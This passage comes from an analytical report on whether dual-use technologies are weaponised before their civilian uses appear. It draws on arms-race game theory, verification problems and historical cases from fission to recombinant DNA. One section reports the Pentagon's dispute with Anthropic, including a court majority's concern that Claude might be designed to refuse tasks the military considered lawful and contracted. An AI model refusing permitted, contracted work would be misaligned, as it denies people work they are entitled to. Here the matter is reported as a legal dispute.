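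The model leaves out several things that give real governments a chance to correct a mistaken fear. They choose again every year, can often see some of what their rivals are building, and can start late and still catch up. The model does explain how a race could start between two governments that both dislike the idea. Baliga and Sjöström cite as a possible example the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, which historians have often blamed on mutual distrust.

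### What talking can change

Talking would seem to be useless for reassuring a rival. A government prefers an unarmed rival whatever it plans to do itself, so even an aggressive government has reason to claim that it is peaceful. Treaties alone do not solve this, because an aggressive government can also sign a treaty that no authority will enforce.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found that exchanging messages can prevent most arms races. In their model, each government sends a message, "Dove" or "Hawk", before deciding whether to build weapons. Sending either message carries no penalty and does not commit the government to anything. In the equilibrium they describe, governments fall into three groups.

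| Cost of arming | Message | What the government then does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | Dove | Arms, unless it is not a committed armer and both sides said Hawk |
| Intermediate | Hawk | Waits if the other side also said Hawk, otherwise arms |
| Highest | Dove | Waits if the other side also said Dove, otherwise arms |

The most and least aggressive governments both send a peaceful message ("Dove"). The most aggressive do so because they want to catch the other side unarmed. Governments in the middle care most about matching what the other side does, and they send a tough message ("Hawk") because it removes doubt about what the other side will do. Both sides wait if both send Hawk, and both arm if only one does.

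This works because the moderately reluctant governments identify themselves by saying "Hawk". In the table of spreading fear, the most reluctant governments armed because they feared the moderately reluctant ones. Now a government that hears "Dove" is facing either a very reluctant government or one of a few very aggressive ones. If the aggressive ones are rare enough, trusting the message is worth the risk.

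With the numbers used above, the dividing lines fall at costs of about 3.6 and 9.3. Neither side arms in 68 percent of cases, both sides arm in 21 percent, and one side arms alone in the rest. Without the messages, both sides would always arm. If only one government in 10,000 were a committed armer, neither side would arm in 96 percent of cases.

The holder with a cost of 6 is in the middle group. It expects to lose 5.3 if it says "Hawk", 5.6 if it says "Dove" and arms anyway, and 7.8 if it says "Dove" and trusts a rival who says the same. A government that would much rather build its civilian project might therefore sensibly begin by sounding belligerent, so tough talk is a poor guide to who will build a weapon early.

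Under this arrangement, a government committed to arming sometimes deceives the peaceful ones. Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk alone cannot prevent this without making an arms race certain. Their historical example is the 1935 naval agreement, in which Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's but never meant to comply. Their model also has equilibria in which talk helps less. In one of these, both sides ignore it and the race happens as it would without talk.

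A more serious limit is that the result holds only if *μ*, the value of being the only one with the weapon, is small. If *μ* is large, most governments will want to arm whatever the other side does, and both sides will know that promises not to arm are worthless.

### Attack before any weapon exists

Chris Phoenix thinks that factories able to copy themselves would give the first country to build them an enormous advantage. If two countries have factories that copy themselves in a day and one country starts ten days earlier, it will have about a thousand times as many as the other for as long as both keep doubling. In GiveWell's notes on his 2014 interview, Phoenix argues that a large enough lead could become a decisive military advantage.

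Phoenix argued that the expectation of a decisive lead could set off an arms race, or tempt a country to attack a rival that was about to get the technology. The attacker might use its existing weapons to devastate the industries the rival needed to develop the technology, or to force the rival to accept very intrusive surveillance. War could therefore begin before anyone had made a weapon with the new technology.

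Restraint would not protect the holder in this situation. Suppose it has built one factory and used it only to make water filters. Its rivals can see that the factory could be making weapons next week, and that by then it would be too late to stop it. In the argument for delay, this latency made waiting safe, but here it is the rivals' reason to attack. A holder that expects to be attacked for what it could build therefore has a reason to build it quickly.

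Phoenix also doubted that deterrence would keep the peace as it did between the nuclear powers. Each side would need to know roughly what the other could do and be confident that it could retaliate. Factories that produced new kinds of weapons every few weeks would make both hard to judge.

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) presents a later model that fits this worry. When conflict causes small losses and the first mover has a large advantage, each side's readiness to fight makes the other readier to fight. Otherwise, toughness on one side tends to make the other back down. If Phoenix is right about the factories, they would give the first mover a large advantage, but the losses from a war between great powers might still be too large for this mutual escalation to occur.

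His argument holds only if a would-be attacker learns about the technology in time and is convinced that it works. If a secret programme gave no warning, rivals would have nothing definite to attack, though some governments might attack on suspicion alone. Attacking a nuclear-armed holder would also risk nuclear retaliation, so such a holder is probably safer from pre-emption than one without nuclear weapons. The factories remain hypothetical, but the general point applies to any technology that rivals expect to give its owner a decisive lead.

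### Why some technologies are easier to limit

Governments that fear each other in this way would benefit from an agreement to hold back, if each could check on the other. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the nature of the technology strongly affects whether such checks are possible. The paper uses "dual-use" in the older sense, from export control.

The first factor is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe call this distinguishability and look at whether the two look different, whether engineers develop them differently, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks the same as one that enriches it for bombs.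 When the uses are hard to tell apart, a government needs more intrusive checks to be sure that its rival isn't cheating.

The other variable is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. The more widely a country uses a technology, the more it reveals by letting a rival inspect it. An inspector who visits a drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones may also learn the weak points of other military drones or pick up trade secrets.

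An agreement therefore has to provide enough information to expose cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected country. The two variables together give four situations.

| | Used for a few purposes | Used for many purposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreement possible if inspections are limited or unnecessary. Example: warships |
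| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections. Example: nuclear technology | Agreement very unlikely. Examples: cyber weapons, and drones since 2006 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this theory on all 24 technologies that, by their criteria, states have used in modern times as weapons or weapons platforms. Five of these changed category over time, which made 29 episodes. For each episode, they wrote a case study, rated both variables as high or low, and examined whether governments had reached an agreement, what inspections it contained and what had obstructed the talks. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one supported it moderately and five were neutral.

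That record is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because Vaynman and Volpe did the rating themselves and some of their predictions are easy to satisfy. For technologies that have few uses but whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, they count both the success of the nuclear inspections and the failure of an early attempt to limit missiles as strong support. They also count motor vehicles as too difficult to control, although they record no attempt to control them.

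Technologies that changed category are better evidence, because the countries involved stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union then used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The Americans insisted on inspecting both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and they agreed on limits.

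Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell what most Soviet satellites were for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no provisions for verification. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both developed spacecraft that could manoeuvre close to a satellite and dock with it, to repair or sabotage it. When they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the Shuttle was not a weapon but couldn't find a way to prove it. Two further attempts in the 1980s also failed, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections thorough enough to work would reveal too much.

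Other explanations are possible. Both countries wanted to reduce the nuclear danger after the Cuban missile crisis, American spy satellites improved, and relations worsened sharply at the end of 1979. But the ban on anti-satellite weapons was already in trouble by then, and the two governments had signed an agreement on missiles in June 1979. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome, but the comparison suggests that it can prevent an agreement that both sides have reason to want.

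Inspections can also reduce the incentive for a pre-emptive attack. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would use visits to civilian nuclear plants for industrial espionage. They accepted that risk partly because Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. West Germany remained latent, and Moscow could verify this. The inspections were tolerable because an inspector learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft by visiting a nuclear plant.

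Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be much harder to limit. Armies and businesses will use it for many purposes, and an inspector might need access to a system's inner workings to know what it is for. In *The GPT Dilemma*, written at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) applies their two variables to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and reaches a similar view. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could also help with battlefield casualties, and one built for customer support could analyse intelligence. He thinks the computing power that goes into such models is the most promising thing to monitor, though it also has both civilian and military uses.

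As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreements on how governments use a technology, since others can observe its effects more easily than its possession. But nobody can detect a violation until the damage is done. Such an agreement might discourage governments from using a weapon but would do little to delay them from building it.

### When a firm holds the technology

If the holder is a firm that would rather not build weapons, its government can still change the firm's calculation. In the example with one team, the civilian project had an advantage of 6, so a government could get the weapon built first by paying the firm more than 6 for it, or by threatening a penalty of more than 6 for refusing. The government might do so because it fears a rival, even if the firm doesn't.

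A dispute in the United States shows how a government can apply this sort of pressure. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's later account in a court petition. By that account, the department insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

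The prohibition on autonomous warfare, the one that concerns weapons, looks more like a delay than a permanent refusal. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that today's AI systems are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He has also accepted that operational decisions belong to the military.

The department rejected the limits. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The government had normally kept this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The label stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so Anthropic risked losing other customers as well as its own contract.

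Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that one upheld designation is enough to put contractors who rely on Claude at legal risk.

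In the passages quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court's majority accepts that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but holds that the law is concerned with what a company does, whatever its reasons. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by the contract. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was not meant for a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly, as Formosa Deportiva reports in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

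In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, defended the designation on television the same day. He argued that the department's suppliers are largely weapons developers, so a product they cannot use to develop weapons is a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He described the company's restrictions as covering weapons development and battlefield management, which is considerably broader than the two limits in Anthropic's petition.

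Michael also said the department was not using Claude for the things Anthropic refuses to allow. So the government has punished the company for its limits without making it give them up. Anthropic can probably withstand the punishment better than most firms. Its shares began trading in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, about 10,000 times the value of the 2025 contract. A small company that depended on defence work might have given in at once.

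The limits also did not keep Claude out of war. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after the talks had collapsed. The company withheld one military use but allowed many others.

Whether Anthropic's refusal delays autonomous weapons depends on the department's other suppliers. If a competitor with an equally good model accepts the department's terms, the department can get the weapons just as soon, and the refusal affects only who helps to make them.

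## Which use came first in past dual-use technologies

Holders of older technologies had to choose between weapons and beneficial uses, so their decisions are some evidence about which reasons for delay matter in practice. The table gives rough dates for six technologies. Organophosphates are a family of compounds that includes many insecticides and the nerve agents. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms.

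| Technology | Principle shown | First weapon or military use | First substantial civilian use | Major war under way or expected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 1831 | 1850s, naval mines | 1840s, telegraph | Not when the telegraph spread |
| Powered flight | 1903 | 1909, army purchase; 1911, bombing | 1919, regular airlines | Arguably expected in Europe |
| Ammonia synthesis | 1909 | 1915, explosives | 1913, fertiliser | Under way from 1914 |
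| Organophosphates | 1936 | 1942, nerve agent production | Mid-1940s, insecticides | Expected, then under way |
| Nuclear fission | 1938 | 1945, atomic bomb | 1954–57, power stations | Expected, then under way |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972–73 | Probably 1980s, Soviet programme | 1982, human insulin | No, but the Cold War continued |

On these dates, military use came first for flight, organophosphates and fission, and civilian use came first for electricity and ammonia. Civilian use probably came first for recombinant DNA too, but most of what outsiders know about the Soviet work comes from defectors.

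Some of the dates depend on what counts as a first use. An airline carried passengers across Tampa Bay for about four months in 1914, but that hardly seems a substantial use. Computers are even harder to classify. In *Concluding Observations*, the closing chapter of a comparative study of how governments control dual-use technologies, Harris says that nuclear technology began with the military, while biology and information technology were civilian first. But she also notes that the first modern computers broke codes and did calculations for the atomic bomb. Whether computing counts as military or civilian first therefore depends on whether it is classified by its earliest machine or by most of its users.

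### Fission

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, nine months before the Second World War began. Physicists elsewhere soon saw that the discovery might lead to a bomb, and several of those who pressed governments to act were refugees from the Nazis. In 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the danger. According to the US Department of Energy, he pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium and that German physicists were studying it.

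Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugees working in Birmingham, argued for building the atomic bomb early. Their *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* told the British government that such a weapon was feasible. They did not know whether Germany was working on one, and thought it quite possible that nobody there had seen how to do it. But if Germany did get the bomb, no shelter could protect large numbers of people, and the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar weapon. They therefore wanted production to start as soon as possible, even if Britain never meant to use the bomb. The American Nuclear Society's account of the document, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, also presents them as reluctant advocates who thought the likely civilian deaths might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use.

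They reasoned like the cautious holder in the earlier example, for whom a small chance that a rival will get a weapon outweighs a valuable civilian project. This is one of the clearest historical cases of that reasoning, because they had first considered defences and concluded that none would work.

The American bomb project began in 1942, and civilian uses had to wait. In 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked a committee under Richard Tolman to consider postwar uses of atomic energy. American Heritage reports that the committee recommended nuclear engines for naval ships and was pessimistic about commercial power. Since even the people planning for peacetime expected little from what became the main civilian use, fear of Germany may not fully explain why the weapon came first. A holder of a dual-use technology who expects little from its civilian use needs very little fear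 of a rival to put the weapon first.

The fear of a German bomb, which had started the American project, turned out to be mistaken. German army officials decided in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the German project stayed small. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found no sign that Germany was close to completing a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the American bomb, because the reason for building it had gone. Almost all his colleagues stayed. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their bomb in July and used it against Japan in August.

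Hospitals and laboratories began receiving radioactive isotopes from a wartime reactor in 1946. Nuclear electricity came later, in December 1951, when an experimental reactor in Idaho lit four bulbs, according to the Department of Energy's history of the period. Lehigh University's *Brief History of Nuclear Energy* lists the next steps as a small Soviet power station at Obninsk in 1954 and the first American commercial reactor, at Shippingport, in 1957. The bomb came about six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and electricity for a public grid came more than fifteen years after it. The exposure gap that opened in 1945 is still open because nobody has an adequate defence against a large nuclear attack.

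### Ammonia

Farmers and makers of explosives both need nitrogen compounds, and before the First World War both relied heavily on nitrate shipped from Chile. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the supply would run out and that wheat-eating countries would go hungry. In July 1909 Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. The German chemical company BASF opened a factory using this method at Oppau in September 1913 and sold its output as fertiliser.

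Before the First World War, the German army showed little interest in BASF's synthetic ammonia because it could buy Chilean nitrate and its planners expected a short war. Once the war began, the British navy cut off shipments from Chile, and the armies used up shells much faster than anyone had planned. In the autumn of 1914 BASF promised the government that it would turn its ammonia into nitrates for explosives, and by May 1915 it was doing so on a large scale.

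If the technology counts as usable from the opening of the Oppau plant, its use in weapons followed about twenty months later, and Germany was at peace for the first eleven of those months. For most of the twenty months, Germany had a latent ability to make explosives using the civilian process, apparently without having planned for it. Once it needed explosives, it took about eight months to produce them this way. Many historians think Germany would otherwise have run out of explosives within a year or two.

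BASF, which held the technology, developed the beneficial use first out of self-interest, because it had millions of potential customers on farms and the army already had a supplier. Nobody had decided to hold back the military use, so no restraint was in place when the war began. The inventor's character doesn't explain the order either, since Haber personally directed Germany's first large poison gas attack, at Ypres in April 1915.

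The civilian use of synthetic ammonia outlasted the military emergency. By common estimates, fertiliser made from it now helps to feed around half of the world's people.

### Organophosphates and aeroplanes

The order was reversed for organophosphates, which came from the same industry. Gerhard Schrader was a chemist at IG Farben, the conglomerate formed in 1925 when BASF merged with other firms. In December 1936, while looking for insecticides, he found a compound that was also extremely dangerous to people. A 1935 decree required German companies to report discoveries of possible military value, so the army soon learned of the compound and classified the work. A factory began producing nerve agent in 1942, but farmers got organophosphate insecticides in quantity only after the war.

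Schrader and his employer had good reason to want an insecticide, and IG Farben was probably as commercially minded as BASF had been in 1913. The difference was that the government was now preparing for war and had arranged to hear about useful discoveries before the public did.

Germany developed nerve agents early but never used them in battle. One likely reason is that Hitler's advisers wrongly believed the Allies had them too, which deterred an attack.

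The Wright brothers, unlike Schrader, wanted to sell to armies from the start. They flew in December 1903, and the US War Department turned down their offer in 1905 because it doubted that they had a working machine. The army bought an aeroplane in 1909. In 1911, Italian airmen dropped the first bombs from aeroplanes, in a war against the Ottoman Empire in Libya. Regular passenger services began only in 1919, when the new airlines could buy surplus military aircraft and hire the pilots who had flown them. Military use seems to have come first because it was easier. The early machines could carry only one or two people, which was enough for observing enemy positions but made them nearly useless for transport.

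### Recombinant DNA

Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from two different sources in 1972, and by 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had shown that bacteria could copy such combinations. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, worried about what this work might create, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US government issued guidelines in 1976. In 1982 regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria, and a hepatitis B vaccine followed in 1986.

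Asilomar, which people often cite as a model of scientists' restraint, addressed the risk of accidents. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 governments had begun signing the convention that bans them.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors. At almost the same time, a few leading Soviet biologists persuaded the Communist Party leadership that the new genetics could produce better weapons and that their country was falling behind in the field. In 1973 and 1974 the government created Biopreparat, an organisation that ostensibly made drugs and vaccines. Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar conference while this weapons programme was beginning. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and according to defectors it had produced genetically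 altered pathogens for military use by the 1980s.

Western governments suspected a programme but did not know its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued in violation of the convention.

American firms and the Soviet state used the same published science but developed its uses in a different order. The firms pursued insulin first because patients would pay for it. The Soviet state, which did not need to please customers, started on weapons immediately, although no major war was under way and its main rival had disarmed. Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating as well. The United States had in fact given up its biological weapons, as a holder should to reassure a rival, but it could not prove that it had no secret laboratories. Volpe, in the Nuclear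 Threat Initiative's essay collection, sees this difficulty in biotechnology generally.

The order of uses therefore depends on how urgently the holders of a technology wanted a weapon, as well as on the technology itself. The table's date for "the first weapon" is the date for whichever holder was in the greatest hurry.

### Electricity

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because many other inventions build on it. Such technologies keep improving for decades, are used almost everywhere, and yield most of their benefits only after other technologies have changed to suit them. Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that these technologies affect armed forces broadly but late. Some of the effect is indirect, since a country with more productive industry can make more weapons of every kind.

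Electricity had military uses almost from the beginning, but they took much longer to become numerous and standard. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War of the 1850s, long before most people had seen an electric light. The next examples in a longer draft of the paper, *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), are French searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870–71 and the telegraph service that helped Prussia mobilise for the Franco-Prussian War. Ding and Dafoe traced when armed forces first introduced, first fought with and fully adopted two kinds of electrical equipment. Even the leading forces did not adopt them widely until just before the First World War, and the slower ones took until the 1920s or later. Radar did not appear until around the Second World War, some seventy years after the first practical dynamos.

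Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy by itself. The big gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919.

Armed forces also had to reorganise, and did not always want to. The US Navy could have had radio by 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers disliked taking orders from shore while commanding a ship. Skilled people were also hard to keep. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army had built its coastal forts to run on direct current while civilian industry was moving to alternating current. It eventually adopted the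 civilian standard because maintaining a separate system cost too much.

People at the time also had little idea what the military uses of electricity would be, so armed forces could not hurry to develop them. Many expected a single spectacular weapon. Richard Gatling, who invented an early machine gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill a whole army at the flip of a switch, and a magazine in 1911 foresaw waves of electricity destroying everything for hundreds of miles. The most important uses turned out to be communication and aiming guns. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than a hundred electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

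Ding and Dafoe compare Britain and Russia to test whether a military needs a strong civilian electrical industry to make good use of electricity. Russia was an early developer of electric mines, and its navy jammed Japanese radio signals in 1904. But it had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical firms, and it imported critical parts. In August 1914 its army went into the Battle of Tannenberg with hardly any working signals equipment and sent messages that the Germans could read. The Germans captured 100,000 of its men. Britain, with a much larger electrical industry, had effective military radio throughout the war.

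Russia was poorer and less organised than Britain in many ways, so this comparison alone would prove little. Ding and Dafoe therefore also look at submarines, which had few civilian uses and needed only a small group of specialists. Russia did much better with these. Its navy launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912, and its best boats matched foreign ones. If general backwardness explained the gap with Britain, it would presumably have held back Russia's submarines as well.

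The comparison is clever but imperfect. Submarines ran on electric motors when submerged, so they were themselves a use of electricity. A country that wants submarines badly enough can also concentrate its few good engineers on them, which it cannot do for every radio in an army of millions. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case but suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not appear until around the 2050s. Armed forces already use AI models in their operations, but this does not contradict the prediction, just as the use of searchlights in 1870 did not mean that armies had electrified.

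Most military uses of electricity came long after civilian uses such as street lighting, but nobody chose the delay. They had to come later because armies depended on engineers, factories and standards that only a large civilian market was likely to produce.

Submarines had no such dependence. Ding and Dafoe put the first modern ones at about 1900, and their military importance was clear before 1914.

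### Countries that could have built the bomb

Fission was quickly used to make weapons in wartime, but it has also had the longest delays before weapons use, if each country is counted separately. Japan has been able to separate plutonium since the late 1970s and has never made a weapon with it.

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted 31 countries that had developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons at some time between 1939 and 2012. Only 10 of them went on to acquire an arsenal, and the other 21 appear to have decided not to.

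That overstates the restraint, because this research counts a country as able to build nuclear weapons if it could enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and some countries could do so only on a tiny scale. In a later book, Fuhrmann raised the total to 33 and divided the countries into finer categories. Lodgaard gives the numbers in a review of the book.

| Furthest stage reached by 2012 | Countries |
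| --- | --- |
| Could make gram quantities in a laboratory | 13 |
| Could make enough for at least one bomb | 10 |
| Built nuclear weapons | 10 |

The 13 countries in the first row were not really latent in this report's sense, because a laboratory that makes only grams of material cannot supply a bomb at short notice. Without them, 20 countries had the material within reach, and half of those acquired the bomb. It is still remarkable that the other half abstained, given how much power the weapon gives its owner, but this is much less reassuring than 21 abstentions out of 31.

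Most of the ten countries that armed built their plants to make bombs and did not pause once they could, so they were latent only in the sense that their weapons were unfinished. The countries that did not arm include several, such as the Netherlands, whose enrichment plants were commercial from the start. If most countries set out with a clear intention one way or the other, the numbers are better evidence of which countries wanted the bomb than of how long a country will wait once it has the choice.

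### Why they did not build it

Matthew Fuhrmann argues that a government gains some of the benefits of a nuclear bomb by being nearly able to build one. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024), a talk about his book, describes three ways this might work. A country can threaten to arm if others provoke it. It can threaten to build a weapon after an attack and then retaliate. Or it can be so close to having a bomb that an enemy cannot be sure it does not already have one. According to a secret Brazilian government document from 1978, this capacity strengthened the country's bargaining power, and a former Japanese defence minister has called Japan's capacity a deterrent.

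Fuhrmann also studied how rivals behaved, using United Nations votes from 1946 to 2010 to measure how closely the foreign policies of pairs of rival countries agreed. After one of the pair acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology and showed no sign of racing for a bomb, agreement rose by 8 to 12 percent for at least six years. When the country was racing for a bomb, agreement fell by 10 to 32 percent.

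The difference between the two groups is large, but it depends on correctly judging what each government intended. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, counts a programme as a race only if the leaders have decided to build the bomb, have broad domestic support and do not intend to turn back. Historians usually judge these conditions after the outcome is known, so a government that got along well with its rivals and then dropped its programme may look more restrained in retrospect than it did at the time. Votes at the United Nations are also very different from decisions about war.

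Volpe (2023) is less optimistic about nuclear latency as a source of influence. He studied governments that used the threat of a bomb to win concessions from the superpowers, and found that some succeeded and many failed. He also argues that a country can get too close to the bomb for others to believe its promise to stop. Fuhrmann thinks being closer generally helps, provided the country can still reassure others.

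Iran shows how hard it is to deter an attack with only the ability to build a bomb. Its officials spoke for years of enrichment as a deterrent in itself, but in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Two months earlier, Fuhrmann had warned that Iran met the technical condition for successful deterrence but not the political one, because many Israeli and American officials thought it was determined to build a bomb. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) still considers Japan, Germany and the Netherlands well placed to deter attacks this way. Few foreigners believe that any of them is secretly rushing to build a bomb.

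All three are also American allies, which suggests a simpler explanation. A country that expects the United States to defend it has less need for its own bomb. Fuhrmann accepts that alliances matter, and describes how allies have used the threat of arming to get more protection. In 1973 Spain, which had not yet joined NATO, gave Henry Kissinger a study indicating that it could build a bomb quickly. The United States also put pressure on the countries it protected. It made South Korea abandon the purchase of a reprocessing plant in 1976 and made Taiwan close down a weapons programme in 1988.

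American protection does not explain every country's decision about nuclear weapons. France had an American guarantee but built the bomb because Charles de Gaulle did not trust that guarantee. Sweden, which stayed out of NATO, kept the option of building a bomb through the 1950s and gave it up in the 1960s, though Swedish leaders may have expected American help in a crisis anyway.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is another candidate. It let governments use inspections of their nuclear plants to show rivals that they were not building weapons. But Iraq and North Korea joined the treaty and still pursued weapons. Governments that did not want the bomb were also the most likely to sign, so we can't infer from a low rate of arming among members how many the treaty dissuaded.

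Cost and public opinion probably mattered as well. Japan, for example, is allied with the United States, belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has strong public opposition to nuclear weapons, and could build a weapon if all of that failed. With ten countries and at least four explanations that usually occur together, no statistical method could determine how much each contributed.

The economic argument for delay, that a holder is too busy with valuable civilian projects to make a weapon, explains only a small part of this history. Civilian nuclear power helped mainly by making it safe to wait, because a country with a large nuclear industry could postpone the decision for decades and still expect to build a bomb fairly quickly. North Korea's example shows that such a country may eventually decide to build one. In the early 2000s, its officials handed Siegfried Hecker, a former director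 of Los Alamos, a glass jar containing plutonium and told the visiting American delegation that they had now seen North Korea's deterrent. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

### Cases that nobody counts

The best-known examples of dual-use technologies, such as the atomic bomb, can make it seem that weapons came first more often than they did. Technologies that became famous weapons get books and films, while those that could have been weaponised but weren't get little attention. Suppose that 100 technologies had both kinds of use, that 20 of them were used as weapons first, and that historians noticed 90 percent of those 20 but only 10 percent of the other 80. They would have 18 cases of weapons first and 8 of civilian use first. Weapons would seem to have come first 69 percent of the time, when the true figure was 20 percent.

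Scholars' lists have the same problem. Ding and Dafoe mention a review of 60 cases of military innovation, drawn from 73 books and articles, that omits electricity. Vaynman and Volpe explain in their online appendix that they left semiconductors, satellite navigation and the internal combustion engine off their list of 24 technologies because these only support or improve weapons. They wanted to study arms control, and governments do not negotiate about things that are not arms. But such a list cannot show how often a dangerous technology stays peaceful, because every item on it became a weapon.

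Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a country that hides its weapons programme appears to have held back. Until 1989, a historian relying on the public record would have described recombinant DNA as a technology that scientists had restrained and doctors had used. South Africa would have been listed among the countries that could build nuclear weapons but hadn't, until President de Klerk announced in 1993 that it had built six and dismantled them. Even inspectors can miss weapons production. After the First World War the Allies sent inspectors to check some 7,000 German factories, and Vaynman and Volpe cite a historian's finding that one firm, Rheinmetall, still made artillery under cover of railway work.

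These two errors push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The first probably matters more for old technologies, whose secrets are now mostly public. The second matters more for recent ones, especially in biology, where a weapons programme can look like a vaccine factory.

The six cases are also less independent than they look. The two world wars explain the dates in four of the rows. The same German chemical industry appears in two of them, and German scientists made the discovery behind a third. The Soviet biological programme was part of an arms race that the atomic bomb had intensified. The ten countries that chose not to build the bomb also influenced each other, since Japan's decision would look very different if South Korea had built one. The same ally protected several of them, so their decisions were far from independent.

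### When delay has happened

War is the most obvious difference between the rows. The three technologies that armies used first all appeared when governments were fighting or expected to fight, if the tension in Europe before 1914 counts, while the other three appeared in calmer times. If war had nothing to do with the order, a perfect split would happen by chance one time in 20.

This evidence is fragile because it depends on how a few cases are classified. No major war was under way when the US Army bought its first aeroplane, and if flight moves to the calm group, the remaining pattern would occur by chance one time in five. And if recombinant DNA counts as weapons first, because the Soviet programme began years before anyone sold recombinant insulin, that chance rises to two in five. The histories of the individual cases are more convincing than the count. Frisch and Peierls gave fear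 of Germany as their reason, and BASF changed its product within months of the outbreak of war.

Peace alone doesn't seem to be enough to delay weapons, as the Soviet biologists showed. Delay has lasted longest where the holder of the technology had another way to meet its military needs. The German army had Chilean nitrate until the blockade, and Japan has had an American security guarantee. This condition is easy to overlook because it doesn't depend on the new technology or its benefits. It can also disappear quickly. The German army lost its nitrate in a few weeks, and allies of the United States have begun to ask what would happen if they lost their guarantee. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country should look at opportunities related to nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann points out that Poland has neither enrichment nor reprocessing facilities, so for now it would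 have to wait regardless.

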